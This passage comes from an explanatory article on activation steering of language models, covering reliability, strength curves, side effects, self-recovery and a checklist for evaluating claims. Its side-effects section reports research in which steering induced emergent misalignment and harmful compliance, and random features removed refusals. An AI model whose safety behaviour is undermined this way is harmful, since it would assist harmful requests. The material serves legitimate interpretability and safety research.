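For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have the mean (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the mean (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the mean vector describes both pairs poorly. Datasets whose differences agreed more closely with their mean tended to have larger effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts.

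Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of activations were better separated along the vector, as measured by Cohen's *d*.

The study compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with instructions or worked examples, and none solved the problem. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Their average performance was similar, and each pushed between 29% and 43% of the prompts the wrong way. A dataset that was hard to steer with one kind of training prompt was usually hard to steer with the others, which suggests that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model. The effects on individual prompts were much less consistent across vectors, so two vectors with the same average performance may fail on different prompts.

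*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from using double spaces to being manipulative or imitating Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies. Vectors with a larger gap between the positive and negative examples did not steer better (correlation −0.045, p = 0.756).

The two results are compatible, because Bas and Novak did not divide the gap by the spread. A gap of 10 with a spread of 20 gives Cohen's *d* of 0.5, while a gap of 2 with a spread of 0.5 gives 4. The raw gap would rank the first vector higher, and Cohen's *d* the second. The outcomes differ as well. Bas and Novak used the final score for the behaviour, which can be high because the model behaves that way anyway, whereas the other study used the change that steering caused. (Their paper is also unclear about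 the gap, which it describes both as a difference in activations and as a difference in behaviour scores.)

Neither study used SAE features, but a researcher could still compare a feature's decoder direction with each difference in activations between a prompt that calls for a skill and one that doesn't. If the direction matches only a few of these differences, the feature may well switch the skill inconsistently.

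General measures of SAE quality seem less useful for this purpose. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares how well 13 Gemma Scope SAEs at one layer help resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Neither the number of active features nor the reconstruction error consistently predicted how well steering balanced safety and usefulness. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) instead tries to predict how single features behave, including how stable their effects are across contexts and how far those effects spread.

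### Why more strength can produce less of the behaviour

Bas and Novak tested strengths from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, the score rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Fluency and relevance to the question fell across the whole range. Averaged over all trials, steered replies scored 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for replies to a prompt that asked for the behaviour. For relevance they scored 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models prompted in this way. If these averages include the highest strengths, they overstate the loss of quality at a well-chosen strength. This is a reason to report quality at the same strength as the main result.

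Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain the rise and fall with a simplified model in which steering acts just before the output. Their assumptions lead to a simple rule:

new probability of a token ∝ old probability × *e*^(*αM*)

Here *α* is the steering strength, and *M* measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely a token is in the examples with the behaviour than in those without it. As *α* increases, a token's probability grows while its *M* is above the average *M* of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. But increasing *α* also makes tokens with a high *M* more likely, so this average keeps rising until it exceeds the *M* of every token except those with the highest *M*.

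Suppose a vector for checking gives "wait" an *M* of 2, "check" an *M* of 1 and "so" an *M* of 0, and these are the only possible next tokens. The table shows their probabilities.

| Strength | "wait" | "check" | "so" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| 1 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| 2 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 3 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| 4 | 73% | 25% | 2% |

The probability of "check" peaks at a strength of about 2.2 and then falls as "wait" becomes dominant. This may be how strong steering produces repetitive text, like the "Since Since Since" in Xie's experiments.

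The best strength also depends on the prompt. If "wait" and "check" both start at 10%, "check" peaks at a strength of about 1.0 instead. A strength of 2 would then be close to the best value for one prompt and well above it for the other.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed their predictions on eleven language models. Their theory concerns difference-of-means vectors and single tokens, so it can't predict whether a longer chain of thought will be correct.

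*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a simpler response, in which the effect of steering on emotion grew steadily with strength. The behaviour flipped at one strength, worked best at another and collapsed at a third. Someone who stopped testing before the collapse would see only a rising curve.

### One vector, four tasks

Even when a curve rises and falls, only the amount of one behaviour changes. The vectors described earlier, which Hewitt trained by gradient descent, are less predictable. One steers the model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and the sum of two others steers it towards a third, unrelated task.

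It is not hard to see how later layers could respond like this. Take three neurons that each set negative inputs to zero, and combine their outputs as

*f*(*s*) = max(0, *s*) − 2 max(0, *s* − 1) + max(0, *s* − 2)

The result is 1 at strength *s* = 1 but 0 at strengths 0, 2 and 3, so the network responds only to a band of strengths. Another group of neurons could respond to a different band. A neuron that computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), where *a* and *b* are the strengths of two vectors, outputs 0 when only one vector is present at strength 1 and outputs 1 when both are. It could start a third behaviour that neither vector starts alone.

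One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, since the model may never produce anything like them by itself. Hewitt replies that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is strange too. He argues that critics who think naturalness matters should define it and show that their definition excludes the counterexamples.

One could define an intervention as natural if it keeps a feature within the range of strengths it has on ordinary text. The model's later layers were at least trained on such values. This definition might exclude Hewitt's vectors, though nobody has shown that it does. It would also exclude much of the steering described so far, including that of Galichin and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues, who added features at twice their highest observed strength.

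Hewitt's experiments are a good reason to test every strength that researchers want to use, although they don't show that an SAE feature for checking will produce a different behavior at double strength.

Combinations of features also need testing. Suppose a model checks its work on 10 of 100 problems normally, on 30 with a planning feature turned up, and on 50 with a checking feature turned up. If the effects added up, the model would check its work on 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 problems with both features turned up. If the actual number is 35, the planning feature interferes with the checking feature, which testing each one alone would not have revealed. Hewitt cites two studies in which steering towards several concepts at once was hard to do reliably, although both also offer ways to make it more reliable.

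### Side effects outside the target task

Steering can change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the target. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They steered a normal Qwen model with a vector derived from another model, which had been trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. The Qwen model gave almost no harmful replies before steering, but afterwards it gave them in all 16 categories of harmful request they tested, most of which were unrelated to the behaviour the other model was trained on.

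The rate of harmful replies rose with strength, then fell as the text degenerated. The researchers counted only coherent replies, so the fall does not mean that the model became safer. The size of the effect varied a good deal by model and layer.

A vector made from bad examples is a special case, and there's no particular reason to expect the same effect from a feature for checking sums. But testing only the narrow task would have missed most of the change. Cao and colleagues also cite work in which random vectors and SAE features made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

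A random feature is a useful control for side effects as well as for the main result. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with the chosen feature made two models refuse more unsafe requests, while steering with a random feature cut refusals of both safe and unsafe requests almost to zero. So if steering with a reasoning feature also reduced refusals, the drop might have nothing to do with reasoning.

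Steering can have side effects that an English-only filter would not detect. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports that steering Qwen2.5 models towards an emotion could make them write Chinese words for that emotion, though the evidence is preliminary.

No test can cover everything a model does. The *SteeringControl* (2025) benchmark measures secondary behaviours alongside the target, so that different methods can be compared on the same tests. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends a less demanding minimum, which is to run small versions of popular benchmarks and measure how much steering raises perplexity on well-written text. It also recommends that researchers show examples where their method fails. Tests of reasoning should also report the share of answers that reach a readable final result, since a damaged answer can otherwise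 be mistaken for a failure to reason.

### Models that recover in the middle of an answer

A model can also start to follow a steering vector and then return to the task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary things, such as how to organise a closet, and amplified an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

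In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The second explanation was much better, though it mentioned an irrelevant law of optics.

This model restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the 7,892 answers contained a restart. Recovery was most common at strengths slightly below the usual setting. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

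Reading the off-topic text is evidently enough to make the model restart, so the restarts don't show that it notices the interference inside itself. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering and let it continue. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, while the steered model in the same comparison did so in 2% to 3%. Steering also makes a good recovery harder, since about 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

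The text explains less of what happens next, when the model stays on topic although the steering continues. The researchers scored how relevant the steered text was in three situations:

- with no helpful text before it, 8.7
- after an on-topic passage of the same length as the model's correction, 30.4
- in the model's own text after it had corrected itself, 54.5

Ordinary on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some process inside the model.

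To look for such a process, the researchers identified 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero reduced the restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a necessity score of about 0.26. Zeroing random features of similar frequency and strength did not reduce successful recoveries. The chosen features therefore contribute to restarts, but the model can usually restart without them.

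Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same, so the model learned to write corrections without getting better at correcting. For the 70B model, a prompt telling it to get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised restarts to 31.7% and successful recoveries to 14.8%.

These experiments used features chosen to be irrelevant to the task. Resistance may be weaker when a feature helps with the task, because the model has less to correct. In the 70B experiments, the researchers took directions from an SAE for layer 50 and added them at layer 33 because that worked better. This mismatch is odd, but vectors built without an SAE produced recoveries at a similar rate, 3.6%.

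Long answers are better scored in parts. If a model follows a feature for its first hundred tokens and then drifts back, the feature looks weak when the score is averaged over the whole answer and strong when only the opening is scored. The problem could get worse in larger models. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study in which contrastive steering became less effective as models grew, and a forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that steering with single vectors may soon fail. The post's prediction is a guess, and at a recovery rate of 3.8%, most steered answers still don't recover.

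### What to look for in a claimed switch

Anyone who reads that a feature switches a skill on or off can check whether the researchers report the following:

1. How many answers steering corrected and how many it spoiled, with the same counts for a second unsteered run.
2. Results on prompts that played no part in choosing the feature or its strength, broken down by wording, subject and answer format.
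3. A curve over several strengths, including negative ones, with the feature's normal range marked on it.
4. Fluency, answer length and the share of finished answers, at the same strength as the main result.
5. Scores on unrelated tasks and on refusing harmful requests.
6. The same measurements for a random feature, a difference-of-means vector and a plain prompt.
7. If the switch uses several features, the effect of each one alone as well as of all of them together.
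8. Complete answers, including some where steering failed, with early and late parts scored separately.
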